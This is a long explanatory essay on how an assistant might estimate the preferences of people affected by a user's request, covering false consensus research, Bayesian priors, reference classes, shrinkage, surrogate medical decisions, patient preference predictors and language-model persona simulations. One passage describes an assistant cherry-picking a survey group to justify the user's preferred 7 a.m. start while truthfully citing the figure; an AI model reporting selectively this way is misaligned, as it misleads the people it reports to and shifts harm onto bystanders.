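People who know nothing about strangers often guess their preferences from their own. Ross, Greene and House (1977) studied this habit in *The "False Consensus Effect"*. They gave each of 320 Stanford undergraduates one of four short stories that ended in a choice. In one, a man outside a supermarket reveals that he has filmed the reader praising the shop and asks permission to use the film in a commercial. The students estimated what percentage of their peers would agree, then said what they would do themselves.

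Students who would have signed the release thought that 75.6 per cent of their peers would sign, while those who would have refused said 57.3 per cent. Averaged over the four stories, students who chose the first option thought 65.7 per cent of their peers would choose it, while students who chose the other option thought 48.5 per cent would. In a further study, 80 students placed themselves in categories for habits, fears, expectations and other characteristics, and estimated how common each category was among college students. On 32 of the 34 usable items, students in a category thought it was more common than students outside it did.

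The students also tended to draw stronger conclusions about the personality of someone who chose differently from themselves. Someone who drills at seven in the morning may therefore think a neighbour who complains is touchy, when the neighbour complained mainly because the noise woke him.

Ross and colleagues defined the false consensus effect as a difference between two groups' estimates, so a group can show it without overestimating how many people agree with it. Of the 80 students who read a story about a speeding ticket with mistakes on it, 54 per cent would have contested the charge in court. Those students underestimated how many of their peers agreed with them, expecting only 48.3 per cent to contest it. They still count toward the effect because the students who would have paid the fine expected even fewer to contest it.

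The psychologist Robyn Dawes replied in 1989 that some difference of this kind is rational. A person's own choice is a sample of one from the population whose choices she is estimating, and she has no reason to throw it away. Suppose she begins by treating every possible share *s* of people who would sign, from 0 to 1, as equally probable, and then notices that she would sign herself. Her own "yes" makes each value of *s* more probable in proportion to *s*, so the density becomes 2*s*. Her new estimate is the average of *s* under that density:

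∫₀¹ *s* × 2*s* d*s* = 2/3

Someone who would refuse should estimate 1/3. Two reasonable people with the same prior would then differ by 33 percentage points, about twice the 17-point difference that Ross and colleagues found.

The students did know something about each other, and the more they knew, the less their own choice should have mattered. After *n* answers from other people, the rational gap under this prior is 1/(*n* + 3). A gap of 17 points is therefore rational for someone who has heard from about three classmates, which is not obviously too few for a question about supermarket commercials. After twenty answers, the gap should be about 4 points. *False Consensus Effect*, a popular summary of the research from Simply Psychology, says the effect persists even when people receive accurate information about others. Dawes's argument supports using oneself as evidence, but not continuing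 to rely on it once much better evidence is available.

### Projecting from the user

An assistant has no experience of its own of early drilling on a Saturday, and the person it knows best is its user. By Dawes's reasoning, it would be wasteful to ignore her reaction. Suppose the assistant treats its 10 per cent prior as if it came from ten people, one of them badly affected. If the user says early drilling would hardly bother her, the estimate falls to 1 in 11, and the expected loss for the building drops from 57.60 to about 54.50 euros. If she says it would ruin her day, the estimate rises to 2 in 11 and the expected loss to about 85 euros, so the assistant books a later start.

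But his argument depends on the sample coming from the right population. A Stanford student is fairly typical of Stanford students, while the user differs from her neighbours because she wants the wall drilled and saves 60 euros if it happens early. People who use assistants may also differ from people who don't. Her willingness to hear her own drill is weak evidence of how people feel about someone else's. The assistant would get better evidence by asking how she would feel if the people upstairs did this to her, preferably before mentioning the 60 euros.

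Projection can also count the user's wishes more than once. Her liking for early starts is already included in the benefit to her. If the assistant assumes that all twelve neighbours share it, the calculation counts it thirteen times, and the terms meant to represent other people mostly repeat what she wants. One answer should therefore move the estimate a little, as in the change from 1 in 10 to 1 in 11, but never replace it.

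### Why a uniform prior is not neutral

Dawes's calculation starts from a uniform prior, which gives every possibility the same probability. In the drilling example this prior is far from neutral, although it looks like the natural default for an assistant that knows nothing and wants to favour nobody. If every share of badly affected neighbours from 0 to 100 per cent is equally probable, the average share is 50 per cent and the expected loss is 192 euros, more than three times the saving. The assistant would then have to hear from eight people in a row who were hardly bothered before its estimate of the share fell below 10.7 per cent.

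The result also depends on how the designer divides the neighbours into types. With two equally probable types, "badly affected" and "hardly bothered", the probability that a neighbour is badly affected is 50 per cent. The designer could just as well split the badly affected into night workers, people who are ill and parents of sleeping babies, and keep "hardly bothered" as the fourth type. If all four are equally probable, the probability rises to 75 per cent and the expected loss is 276 euros. Keeping the badly affected as one type and splitting the others into early risers, heavy sleepers and people who are away for the weekend gives 25 per cent and 108 euros. Splitting "hardly bothered" into nine types brings the probability back to 10 per cent, which is low enough for the builders to come at seven.

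The problem remains on a continuous scale. Suppose a neighbour's loss can lie anywhere from 2 to 30 euros. If every euro amount in that range is equally probable, the average is 16 euros and the building's total is 192. If every doubling is equally probable, so that a loss between 2 and 4 euros is as likely as one between 8 and 16, the average is about 10.30 euros and the total about 124. Each prior is uniform on its own scale, and someone who knows nothing about the losses has no reason to prefer either scale.

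Even the figure of 2/3 depends on the choice of prior. Dawes's prior treats every possible share of "yes" answers as equally probable. If one instead treats every assignment of "yes" and "no" to particular people as equally probable, each person's answer is like a separate coin toss. A person's own answer then gives her no information about anyone else's, so her estimate stays at 1/2.

Stewart represents ignorance by the set of all probabilities, which avoids this dependence because redescribing the possibilities leaves the set unchanged. But it makes learning impossible, because someone who starts with every probability from 0 to 1 still has all of them after any amount of evidence. Stewart points out that this does no harm in a thought experiment about justice, where nobody is supposed to learn anything. An assistant that started this way would put the neighbours' expected loss somewhere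 between 24 and 360 euros, and the note asking couriers not to ring before noon would not narrow the range. To learn from the note, the assistant has to start with a prior that makes some shares more probable than others. A count of how many people work nights is a less arbitrary basis for that prior than a designer's list of types.

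## Estimating from population statistics

Suppose a national survey finds that drilling at 7 a.m. on a Saturday would badly affect 10 per cent of adults, the same figure the drilling example has used so far. The assistant can use this figure as a population-level proxy, a statistic about a group used to estimate the preferences of a member whose own preferences are unknown. Before applying it to twelve neighbours on one staircase, the assistant still has to check whether the survey covered the right group and who in that group replied.

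### Choosing a reference group

All twelve neighbours are adults in this country. Suppose they also live in a large city, own their flats, and live within a kilometre of a hospital, and that the survey includes a figure for each group.

| Reference group | Share badly affected | Expected loss for the building | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults in the country | 10 per cent | 57.60 euros | 7 a.m. |
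| Adults in the city | 12 per cent | 64.30 euros | Later |
| People who own their homes | 8 per cent | 50.90 euros | 7 a.m. |
| People who live near a hospital | 20 per cent | 91.20 euros | Later |

All four of these invented figures could be correct at once, even though two of them support the early start and two rule it out. Philosophers and statisticians call this the reference-class problem. A person belongs to many groups, the share differs between groups, and the shares alone don't show which group to use.

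A common answer is to use the narrowest group with reliable figures. This is sensible, since people near hospitals probably resemble these neighbours more than the whole country does. But a national survey may include only three people who own a flat near a hospital in this city, which is too few to give a reliable figure. The assistant can't work out the missing figure from the other four either. The share among these owners could be well above 20 per cent if they are mostly nurses who wanted a short walk to work, or below 8 per cent if they are mostly retired couples.

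The choice of group also makes it easy to cheat on the user's behalf. An assistant that goes through the groups until one of them justifies 7 a.m. will settle on homeowners, and it can truthfully report that the figure comes from a survey. A developer can prevent this by fixing the method before any particular decision comes up, for instance by testing which groupings best predict the answers of respondents whom the calculation left out. (Some groupings, such as religion, may predict well and still be objectionable, but that is a moral question and not a statistical one.)

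### Looking past the average

After choosing a group, the assistant needs to know how its members differ, because an average can mislead as badly as the most common answer. Suppose people in the city wake at eight on Saturdays, on average. Starting to drill at nine could still wake one neighbour in ten, because the average would be eight if 90 per cent of people woke at 7.40 and 10 per cent at eleven.

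The average loss also doesn't show how much the number of badly affected neighbours could vary. If 10 per cent of people are badly affected and the neighbours are independent of each other, the building has 1.2 badly affected neighbours on average. The chance that it has none is about 28 per cent, the chance of exactly one is 38 per cent, and the chance of two or more is 34 per cent. An assistant that only minimises expected loss can ignore this spread. The spread matters if the user would refuse to take a one-in-three chance of ruining at least two people's mornings, or if she is wondering whether to knock on some doors first.

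### Combining a small sample with a large one

Now suppose the residents' association has asked ten people on the street about early building work, and four of them would be badly affected. From this sample alone, the assistant would estimate the share at 40 per cent and the expected loss at about 158 euros. Ten people is a very small sample, but ignoring it would discard the only evidence about this particular street.

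The usual compromise is shrinkage, which pulls an estimate from a small sample toward the average of a larger population. Let *m* be the national share and *k* the strength with which the assistant holds it, expressed as a number of observations. If *x* of *n* local people are badly affected, the combined estimate is

(*k* × *m* + *x*) / (*k* + *n*)

With a national share of 10 per cent and a strength of 100, the assistant reasons as if it had already asked 100 people on this street and found 10 of them badly affected. Adding the local answers gives 14 out of 110, or 12.7 per cent. The expected loss rises from 57.60 to about 66.80 euros, so the early start is no longer justified.

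The result depends heavily on *k*. It is tempting to set it to the number of people in the national survey, but that would be a mistake. A survey of a million people would establish the national share very precisely without showing how far one street might depart from it. The strength should reflect how much streets differ. If their true shares follow a beta distribution, the standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1, then the standard deviation between streets is

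√(*m* × (1 − *m*) / (*k* + 1))

A strength of 100 therefore amounts to a belief that most streets lie within a few percentage points of the national share.

| Strength of the national figure | Standard deviation between streets | Combined estimate | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 points | 25 per cent | 108 euros |
| 100 | 3 points | 12.7 per cent | 66.80 euros |
| 410 | 1.5 points | 10.7 per cent | 60 euros |
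| 1,000 | 0.9 points | 10.3 per cent | 58.60 euros |

The early start is worthwhile only if the strength is above 410. Someone with survey results from many streets can estimate the strength by checking how much more the results vary than they would by chance, but someone with results from only one street has to guess.

Shrinkage reduces the average error across many streets, but it makes the estimates for some unusual streets worse. If this street is full of nurses and 40 per cent is right, an estimate of 12.7 per cent is far too low, and the error affects the people who most needed the assistant to notice them. More local evidence would reduce this error. If 40 people out of 100 gave the same answer as the four, the combined estimate would be 25 per cent.

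There is another reason to be careful with the ten local answers. If the street were like the rest of the country, a random sample of ten would include four or more badly affected people only about 1.3 per cent of the time. Either the street is different or the sample wasn't random, and people who hate noise are surely more eager to answer questions about it.

### Correcting for who answered

An assistant's most convenient source of data is its own users, but a large sample of them has the same bias as a single user. For example, the person who mentions building work is usually the one who ordered it. Users are also likely to be more comfortable with technology than other people, and are often younger.

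The raters who helped to train the assistant are another skewed sample. A rater compares a model's possible answers, and the developer then trains the model to produce more answers like the ones raters prefer. Raters need the time, equipment and language skills for this work, which excludes many bystanders. They also tend to judge an answer from the position of whoever asked the question. A rater who reads that the assistant has booked the builders for seven and saved 60 euros will probably consider whether this is good service for the user, rather than how it affects the neighbour upstairs. Hiring a more representative group wouldn't solve that problem unless someone also asked them to consider the neighbour's position.

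Reweighting can correct some of the skew. Suppose 1,000 users answer a question about early drilling. Of these, 800 are under 45, and 6 per cent of them would be badly affected. The other 200 are older, and their share is 16 per cent. Together that makes 80 people, or 8 per cent, which puts the expected loss at 50.90 euros and favours the early start. But suppose the census shows that half of all adults are 45 or over. The assistant should then count each older user 2.5 times and each younger one 0.625 times, so that each age group makes up half of the total. The weighted share is

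0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 16 = 11 per cent

and the expected loss is about 61 euros, which just rules out the early start.

The correction makes the estimate less precise, because it now depends heavily on 200 people. A standard approximation for the number of equally weighted answers that would be as informative is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. Here it gives 640, so the weighting reduces precision as much as losing 360 respondents would.

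A more serious problem is that reweighting assumes older users resemble older people who don't use the assistant. Suppose half of all older people are non-users, and 24 per cent of those would be badly affected because more of them are ill. The true share is then 20 per cent among older people and 13 per cent among all adults, but the weighted estimate stays at 11 per cent however many users answer. Weights also can't represent groups missing from the sample. If the survey was done by telephone on weekday mornings and no night workers picked up, there would be no answers from them to weight. And the correction works only for characteristics whose shares in the population are known. A census can supply ages and occupations, but it doesn't record who sleeps badly.

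These difficulties are worse for what a language model has learned from its training text, because much of that text doesn't record its author's age or job. Developers can try to get around this by having the model simulate the answers of particular kinds of people, but then they need real answers to check the simulation against.

### How well relatives guess

Medical researchers have checked such estimates against real answers for decades. Doctors may have to decide about resuscitation or a ventilator when a patient is unconscious or has severe dementia and cannot be asked. In most American states they turn to a surrogate, usually a close relative, who is supposed to make the choice the patient would have made, a standard called substituted judgment.

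Researchers test how well surrogates predict patients' choices by studying people who can still answer for themselves. They describe a situation, such as being in a coma after a stroke, and ask the person whether she would want treatment. They separately ask her surrogate to predict her answer. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, combined 16 such studies, with 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates whom the patients had chosen were no more accurate than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not improve accuracy.

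That last finding is surprising, and the evidence is more mixed than the pooled result suggests. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024) lists studies in which agreement ranged from 33 to 100 per cent, with a median of 71. In one of them, by Sulmasy and others (1994), prior discussion was associated with a 29 per cent increase in accuracy. But *I Wish I Knew* (2025) cites research in which discussion only made surrogates less likely to admit that they didn't know. Perhaps many families discuss these matters too generally to settle a question about ventilators.

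An accuracy of 68 per cent is also hard to interpret without knowing how people's answers divide. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* (2013) covers 200 pairs of patients and surrogates and four decisions about stroke treatment. The surrogates were right 76.5 per cent of the time overall, and 96 per cent of the time when the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who always said "yes" would have been right 97.5 per cent of the time.

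Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for this. It is

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

where the chance figure comes from how often each side says yes. For the drug, chance alone would produce 95.1 per cent agreement, so kappa is only 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect. For a decision about joining a clinical trial with an adaptive design, it was −0.02, which means that the surrogates might as well have tossed coins. The default that treats every neighbour as hardly bothered can look accurate for the same reason.

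Some of the surrogates' mistakes may come from their own attitudes. The couples in *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* (2020) believed they should respect their partners' wishes but could not entirely set aside their own, and different attitudes to risk may explain some of the errors. Ross and colleagues found similar projection among Stanford students, although the couples here had lived together.

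People don't always recommend the treatment a patient has requested in writing. HealthDay's *Surrogates Less Likely to Recommend Life-Sustaining Treatment for Patients With Dementia* (2026) reports that Lauren Hersch Nicholas and colleagues asked 5,965 people what surrogates should choose for seriously ill older adults. When the patient had asked in writing for life-sustaining treatment, participants recommended it 41 per cent of the time if the patient had dementia and 66.3 per cent of the time if not. Respondents were evidently judging what ought to happen as well as what the patient wanted, and surveys about noisy neighbours could easily mix up the two in the same way.

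### A rule that knows nothing about the patient

Relatives so often mispredict what a patient would want that a statistic about strangers might do as well. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler tested this idea in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007). They drew on American opinion research to write a single rule that uses only the patient's prognosis. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if she has at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. Otherwise, it predicts that she doesn't.

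The researchers compared the rule with surrogates on the earlier scenarios that had enough data. The rule was right in 78.5 per cent of cases and the surrogates in 78.4 per cent. Both figures are higher than the 68 per cent in the review, probably because the comparison left out many of the harder scenarios. Some of the remaining scenarios were vague about the odds of recovery, so the researchers had to treat a phrase like "unlikely" as a negative prognosis.

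A rule that uses no information about the individual patient could predict her wishes as accurately as someone who may have lived with her for forty years, but the two won't necessarily be wrong about the same people. Shalowitz and colleagues cite a survey in which 75 per cent of 1,311 American adults would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. A rule that follows this majority will be wrong about every patient who does want to be kept alive, while a daughter has some chance of knowing that her father is one of them. The researchers acknowledge this problem and note that some cultural and religious groups have systematically different wishes about the end of life. They propose collecting more data so that a later version of the rule could recognise such patients.

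They illustrate this with a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD and severe Alzheimer's disease who develops pneumonia. If 90 per cent of highly educated Native American men over 50 would refuse antibiotics in his situation, they say, that is strong evidence that he would too. The reference-class problem arises again here in a stark form. Surveys may include few such men, and his doctors could also compare him with all men of 70 or with everybody who has a PhD.

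### From group averages to personal predictors

Annette Rid and David Wendler developed the idea into a formal proposal in 2014, calling it the patient preference predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) describes it, researchers would survey many people about their age, education, religion, health, values and experiences, and about what treatment they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then compare an incapacitated patient with these respondents and estimate the probability that she would want a given treatment.

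No one built a version with machine learning for more than a decade. Starke and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, used answers from 1,811 Swiss participants in a population-representative survey of health and ageing. They trained one model on demographic data, another on information that a hospital would probably have on file, and a third on richer data about the person's preferences. Each model predicted whether a participant would want resuscitation if her heart and breathing stopped. The best accuracy was 70.6 per cent in fivefold cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on four-fifths of the data and tests it on the rest. All three models predicted this more accurately than the participants' partners did.

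The partners were right about 58 per cent of the time, according to *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, an episode of Code & Cure, a podcast by a physician and an AI researcher. The presenters add that quite a few partners answered "I don't know", and that demographic facts such as age and sex predicted people's wishes better than their stated values did. This account is second-hand, but it suggests some caution about the comparison. If "I don't know" counted as wrong, the partners were at a disadvantage against models that always guess. The 70.6 per cent also needs a baseline. If 65 per cent of the participants wanted resuscitation, for example, a model that predicted "yes" for everyone would be right 65 per cent of the time.

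The demographic model is the closest parallel to an assistant with no personal data about a bystander. Its success against partners is mildly encouraging, although the assistant will seldom have a representative survey on the exact question it faces. The study tested predictions on survey answers rather than in a clinical trial, so it doesn't show whether using such a predictor in a hospital would lead to better decisions.

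In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) propose going beyond group statistics by fine-tuning a language model, which means training it further on a smaller body of text. That text would be what the patient has written or what others have recorded about her, and could include emails, medical records, questionnaires, and her choices in specially designed experiments. Their example is S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted. Most women of her age and background might not want doctors to continue tube feeding, but her own writing might show that she would want it. The model should also estimate how certain she was, how strong her preferences were, and how much she would want her family to take part.

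Earp and colleagues argue that their predictor would only have to beat human surrogates, whose accuracy they put barely above chance. That estimate is harsh if the benchmark is 68 per cent on yes-or-no questions, though the kappa values in the stroke study support it. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), they say that they have not yet completed and formally tested a prototype. They regard the Swiss models as a preliminary version of their idea, built with somewhat different methods.

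*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) argues that a predictor of this kind faces a dilemma. If a patient has left clear evidence of what she wanted, her family can read it without a language model. If she hasn't, the model has to rely on correlations from other people, which the personalised version was meant to avoid. This seems to overlook patients who leave partial evidence, where a model might find a pattern across thousands of emails that no relative would have time to read. But the argument applies rather well to strangers, because an assistant can't personalise its predictions about someone whose words it has never seen, however good its language model is.

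As Earp and colleagues discuss, predictors of patients' preferences are hard to test because nobody can ask an unconscious patient whether the prediction was right, and if she recovers, the illness may have changed her mind. Researchers therefore have to ask healthy people hypothetical questions. Preferences also change in less extreme circumstances. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) cites a review in which roughly 30 per cent of patients changed their preferences in unpredictable ways, so even a perfect record of what someone once wanted can mislead. Neighbours are easier to study because a developer could survey people who live next to building sites, compare their answers with the assistant's estimates, and find out how far off its default prior is.

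### Prediction and respect for autonomy

Many critics of these predictors would still object if the predictions were more accurate. In substituted judgment, *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) separates the factual question of what the patient would have decided from the moral claim that doctors should act on the answer. Statistics can help only with the factual question.

Earp and colleagues report that the philosophers Stephen John and Nathaniel Sharadin make a strong version of the objection. They argue that a decision on behalf of a formerly autonomous person should draw only on the reasons, values and evidence that she would have considered herself. If S would have wanted treatment to continue because of her faith, the fact that other women of 26 would refuse it should play no part in the decision, even if it happened to produce the right result, because she never made decisions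 based on being 26. John and Sharadin also object that a machine can't appreciate the reasons behind someone's preferences.

Part of the reply from Earp and colleagues is to use a patient's own words, which answers much of the complaint about irrelevant data. They also point out that nobody requires relatives to appreciate the patient's reasons. If a brother correctly reports what S told him last month, doctors will generally accept it even if he has no idea why she felt that way, and many patients can't explain their own preferences when clinicians ask. This argument is convincing about the double standard, but it gives less support to the purely demographic predictor, since the brother is at least passing on something that S said.

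The philosopher Jakob Mainz raises a different objection, that people can have preferences about how others find out what they want. A patient might hate the idea of an algorithm working out her wishes from her age and sex, or from her old social media posts. Earp and colleagues answer that using the predictor should be voluntary wherever possible, and that patients should be able to exclude some kinds of data. They also cite a finding that only 21.8 per cent of patients still gave priority to their family's involvement after learning that surrogates often don't know what patients want.

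In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (2022), 21 of 26 people who had acted as surrogates supported the idea of a predictor. The other five would not use one because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests, not the patient's predicted wishes. Participants commonly thought that surrogates should control how the decision is made. Some also worried that hospitals might use predictors to deny expensive care, or that the predictions would be biased against minorities.

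Part of the autonomy objection loses its force when the person is a neighbour rather than a patient. A doctor who relies on a predictor is making the patient's decision for her, about her own body. An assistant that books builders is making the user's decision, and it consults statistics only to find out whom that decision would hurt. Because it doesn't claim to choose for the neighbour, it needs much less of a mandate from him, and ignoring the statistics would show his autonomy no more respect.

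Mainz's objection is harder to set aside, because the reply to it relies on patients being able to accept or refuse a predictor in advance, and a stranger doesn't know that one exists. He may well prefer to be asked, even if the guess would be accurate. Hospitals are looking for ways to ask people earlier. Northeastern University (2026) describes a pilot study in which 49 of 55 emergency patients completed a conversation with an AI voice assistant about their wishes in serious illness. This was possible because the hospital already knew who its patients were. The user in the drilling example likewise knows which twelve doors to knock on, but an assistant that drafts a public notice or changes shared software often can't tell whom to ask.

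## Language models as stand-ins for strangers

Few surveys cover how people feel about a neighbour's builders drilling at seven on a Saturday, but a language model will answer almost any question. Researchers and companies have begun to use models in place of survey respondents, and an assistant could likewise have a model answer as each of the twelve neighbours.

This method, called persona prompting, begins with a description of a person. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) includes a typical prompt, with instructions to role-play someone of a certain age, gender, religion, education and household income, and to answer as this specific person would, without hedging. For the drilling example, the prompt might describe a 52-year-old bus driver who owns a flat in a large city.

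One answer shows very little, so researchers usually collect many. A language model picks each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. If 4 out of 100 simulated neighbours would be badly affected, the assistant can use 4 per cent as its estimate, for an expected loss to the building of about 37.40 euros. Researchers can also ask for the percentages directly. The prompt in *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) has each persona divide 100 points among the possible answers.

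Variation among a hundred samples is easily mistaken for variation among a hundred people. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) splits the variance of human answers, a measure of how spread out they are, into two parts:

variance of all answers = average variance within a person + variance between people's average answers

A bus driver might answer the same question differently on different days, and he also differs from the nurse who lives downstairs. Sampling one prompt repeatedly shows only how much the model's output varies, which may not match either the variation within one person or the variation between people. Changing the description of the person from prompt to prompt helps if the model's answers then change as real people's would. But two bus drivers of the same age can sleep very differently, and a description that gives only age and job doesn't distinguish them.

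### Average, spread and individual

Suppose that nine of ten people would lose 2 euros from the drilling and the tenth would lose 30, so the average loss is 4.80 euros. A simulation that assigns everyone a loss of 4.80 matches the average but not the spread. A simulation that produces nine losses of 2 euros and one of 30, but assigns the 30-euro loss to the wrong person, matches both the average and the spread but fails to predict individual losses.

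Researchers often test only the average answers of simulated respondents. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) reviewed 52 empirical papers that used simulated respondents. Of these, 35 tested only average answers, 11 tested the spread of answers, and 6 compared predictions with each participant's own answers. None of those 6 reported whether predicting the average human answer for everyone would have worked as well.

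The choice of starting time depends only on the average loss, but a simulation with too little spread can get even the average badly wrong. A model that gives the typical answer every time leaves out the rare large losses, just like the default that treats everybody as the most common neighbour.

### From silicon samples to interviews

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) traces the current interest in simulated respondents to 2023 work by Argyle and co-authors. Argyle's group gave a model demographic descriptions and found that its answers reproduced aggregate patterns in American political surveys. They called the simulated respondents "silicon samples". In the same year, Santurkar and co-authors found that the opinions models express match those of some demographic groups more closely than others, so a model given no description does not provide a neutral average of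 public opinion. Ahn and colleagues later rescored the predictions from Argyle's group person by person and found that the average answer of the other respondents predicted individuals' answers more accurately than the model did.

A third line of work gives the model much more information. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI voice interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. The participants also took the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, twice, two weeks apart. An early version of the paper became well known for the result that simulated people matched participants' answers 85 per cent as well as participants matched their own earlier ones. The revised version uses Claude Opus 5.5 and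 gives the plain accuracy for 150 survey questions.

| Basis of the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35 per cent |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3 per cent |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7 per cent |
| A demographic description | 60.4 per cent |
| The two-hour interview | 69.4 per cent |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8 per cent |
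| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5 per cent |

Predictions based on the interview score ten points higher than the most common answer. Those based on the demographic description score one point higher, which Park and colleagues regard as roughly a tie. Even a fifth of the interview transcript, about 24 minutes of talk, gave 67.1 per cent. But a stranger hasn't given the assistant 24 minutes of talk, so he belongs at best in the row for demographic descriptions, and only if the assistant knows his age, politics and so on.

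The tie is more favourable to the model than it looks. Finding the most common answer required surveying a thousand people, and the model came as close without being given their answers. However, the General Social Survey is public and much discussed, so the model may have learned a good deal about the answers in training. Its training would have helped it less with drilling.

Interviews also didn't help predict choices about real money. In five economic games, such as deciding how much of a sum to give to another player, the average error on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.29 with the interview and surveys, 0.27 with demographics alone, and 0.28 when predicting the sample's average choice for everyone. What people say about themselves may be a poor guide to how much they would give up for somebody else or pay to stay asleep.

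### Twins of survey respondents

In this literature, a digital twin is a model that receives a large amount of information about one real person and answers new questions as that person. Peng, Gui and colleagues ran the largest test of the idea in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025). They built twins of 1,784 Americans from each person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, economic preferences and other topics. They then ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, from willingness to share a news article to attitudes toward hiring algorithms, and compared each twin's answers with those of the real person.

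Accuracy here measures how close a twin's answer is to the person's. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that predicts 6 when the person answers 5 is off by one point out of a possible six, which scores 0.833. The full twins scored 0.748, twins with only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, and the model with no personal information scored 0.734. Random answers already scored 0.629. Adding the 500 answers therefore did not detectably improve accuracy over demographic facts alone.

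The extra data did help somewhat in ranking people. The correlation between twins' and humans' answers measures whether people who gave higher answers also had twins who did, with 1 being perfect. It rose from 0.145 for twins given only demographics to 0.197 for twins given everything. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. Demographic twins might both say 3, while full twins say 3 and 5. All four twins are off by one point, but only the full twins put the two people in the right order.

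Peng and colleagues used the model without personal information as their main benchmark, rather than the human average. Ahn and colleagues added a comparison with the human average for Peng's dataset and three others. In all four, the average answer of the other participants predicted each person's answer better than the language model did, by between 1.1 and 2.9 points out of 100.

People's inconsistency could explain part of this, since nobody can predict an answer that changes at random. To measure how much, Ahn and colleagues used a survey that had asked the same people the same questions twice. About 61 per cent of the variance in how people differed from the average answer was stable, and most of that stable variance was specific to the combination of person and question. Their example is someone who likes jazz more than most people do and cilantro less. A general description of that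 person reveals neither fact. The model recovered about a tenth of this specific variation, while the person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58 per cent. For the bus driver, the equivalent facts are whether he wears earplugs and which side of the wall his bed is on.

Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) got better results in *Synthetic Personalities* with twins built from the German Socio-Economic Panel, which has surveyed people for 41 years. They tested the twins on 183 questions that they had withheld. The best accuracy was 78.8 per cent by the same closeness measure, and the best correlation was 0.590, about three times as high as in the American mega-study. Their experiment compares ways of building twins, so the 78.8 per cent doesn't by itself show that twins predict better than the average answer. Reaching that accuracy also required hundreds of earlier answers per person.

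*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that information about people improved the overall distribution of simulated answers much more than the match with each person's answers. The study simulated members of a Dutch panel with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Here, too, the benchmark was a model without a description, not the human average. On the panel's core questions, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8 per cent of people's answers exactly with no description and 50.7 per cent with 34 background facts. The best setting, which also drew on earlier answers, reached 53.6 per cent. The distance from the human distribution, where zero means identical, fell from 0.530 without a description to 0.375 with background facts and about 0.30 with earlier answers. The simulations did worst on subjective questions and on people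 with unusual answers.

An assistant that can't interview a stranger might use the stranger's online posts instead. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four older models people's Facebook posts and had them fill in a personality questionnaire as those people. Answers based on the posts weren't consistently more accurate than answers based on general population tendencies, and more text didn't reliably reduce the error. The models did best on people near the middle of each trait and often placed people at the extremes too close to the middle. Such errors matter because the assistant most needs to identify people like a neighbour who is extremely sensitive to noise. Newer models may infer more from the same posts.

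### Flatter groups and wider gaps

Models given only a demographic label tend to make members of a group too alike. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, compared four models from 2023 with 3,200 people across 16 identities, such as Black women, Baby Boomers and people with impaired vision. For each identity and question, they collected a hundred free-text answers from a model and a hundred from people. The models' answers were less varied on nearly every measure. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of five possible positions in a hundred attempts.

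Raising the temperature didn't solve this. At 1.4, GPT-4 began to produce nonsense, and its answers still varied less in meaning than people's did.

Wang and colleagues also asked people to answer on behalf of groups they didn't belong to. For some identities, the models' answers resembled these outsiders' imitations more than members' own answers. This was true in 18 of 24 comparisons when the question was what life is like for someone with impaired vision. One GPT-4 answer about immigration, written as someone with impaired vision, focused on being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border. This is probably because online text seldom records who wrote it, so a passage that mentions blind people may well come from someone who can see. These comparisons don't test whether a model beats the population average.

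Chen and colleagues tested newer models against simple baselines. They took ten questions from the General Social Survey and sixteen from the World Values Survey, which covers 63 countries in their data, and had four models predict respondents' answers from their demographics. Their main baseline was a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. On the American questions, the models at best tied with the table. On the international ones, they were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate. Both results include Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most recent large model in the test.

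The models also exaggerated how much demographics matter. Among real Americans, political leaning explains about 1.5 per cent of the variation in confidence in banks. In the simulated answers it explained up to 67 per cent. This may seem to conflict with the evidence that models make people too similar, but the two errors reinforce each other:

share explained by group = variance between groups / (variance between groups + variance within groups)

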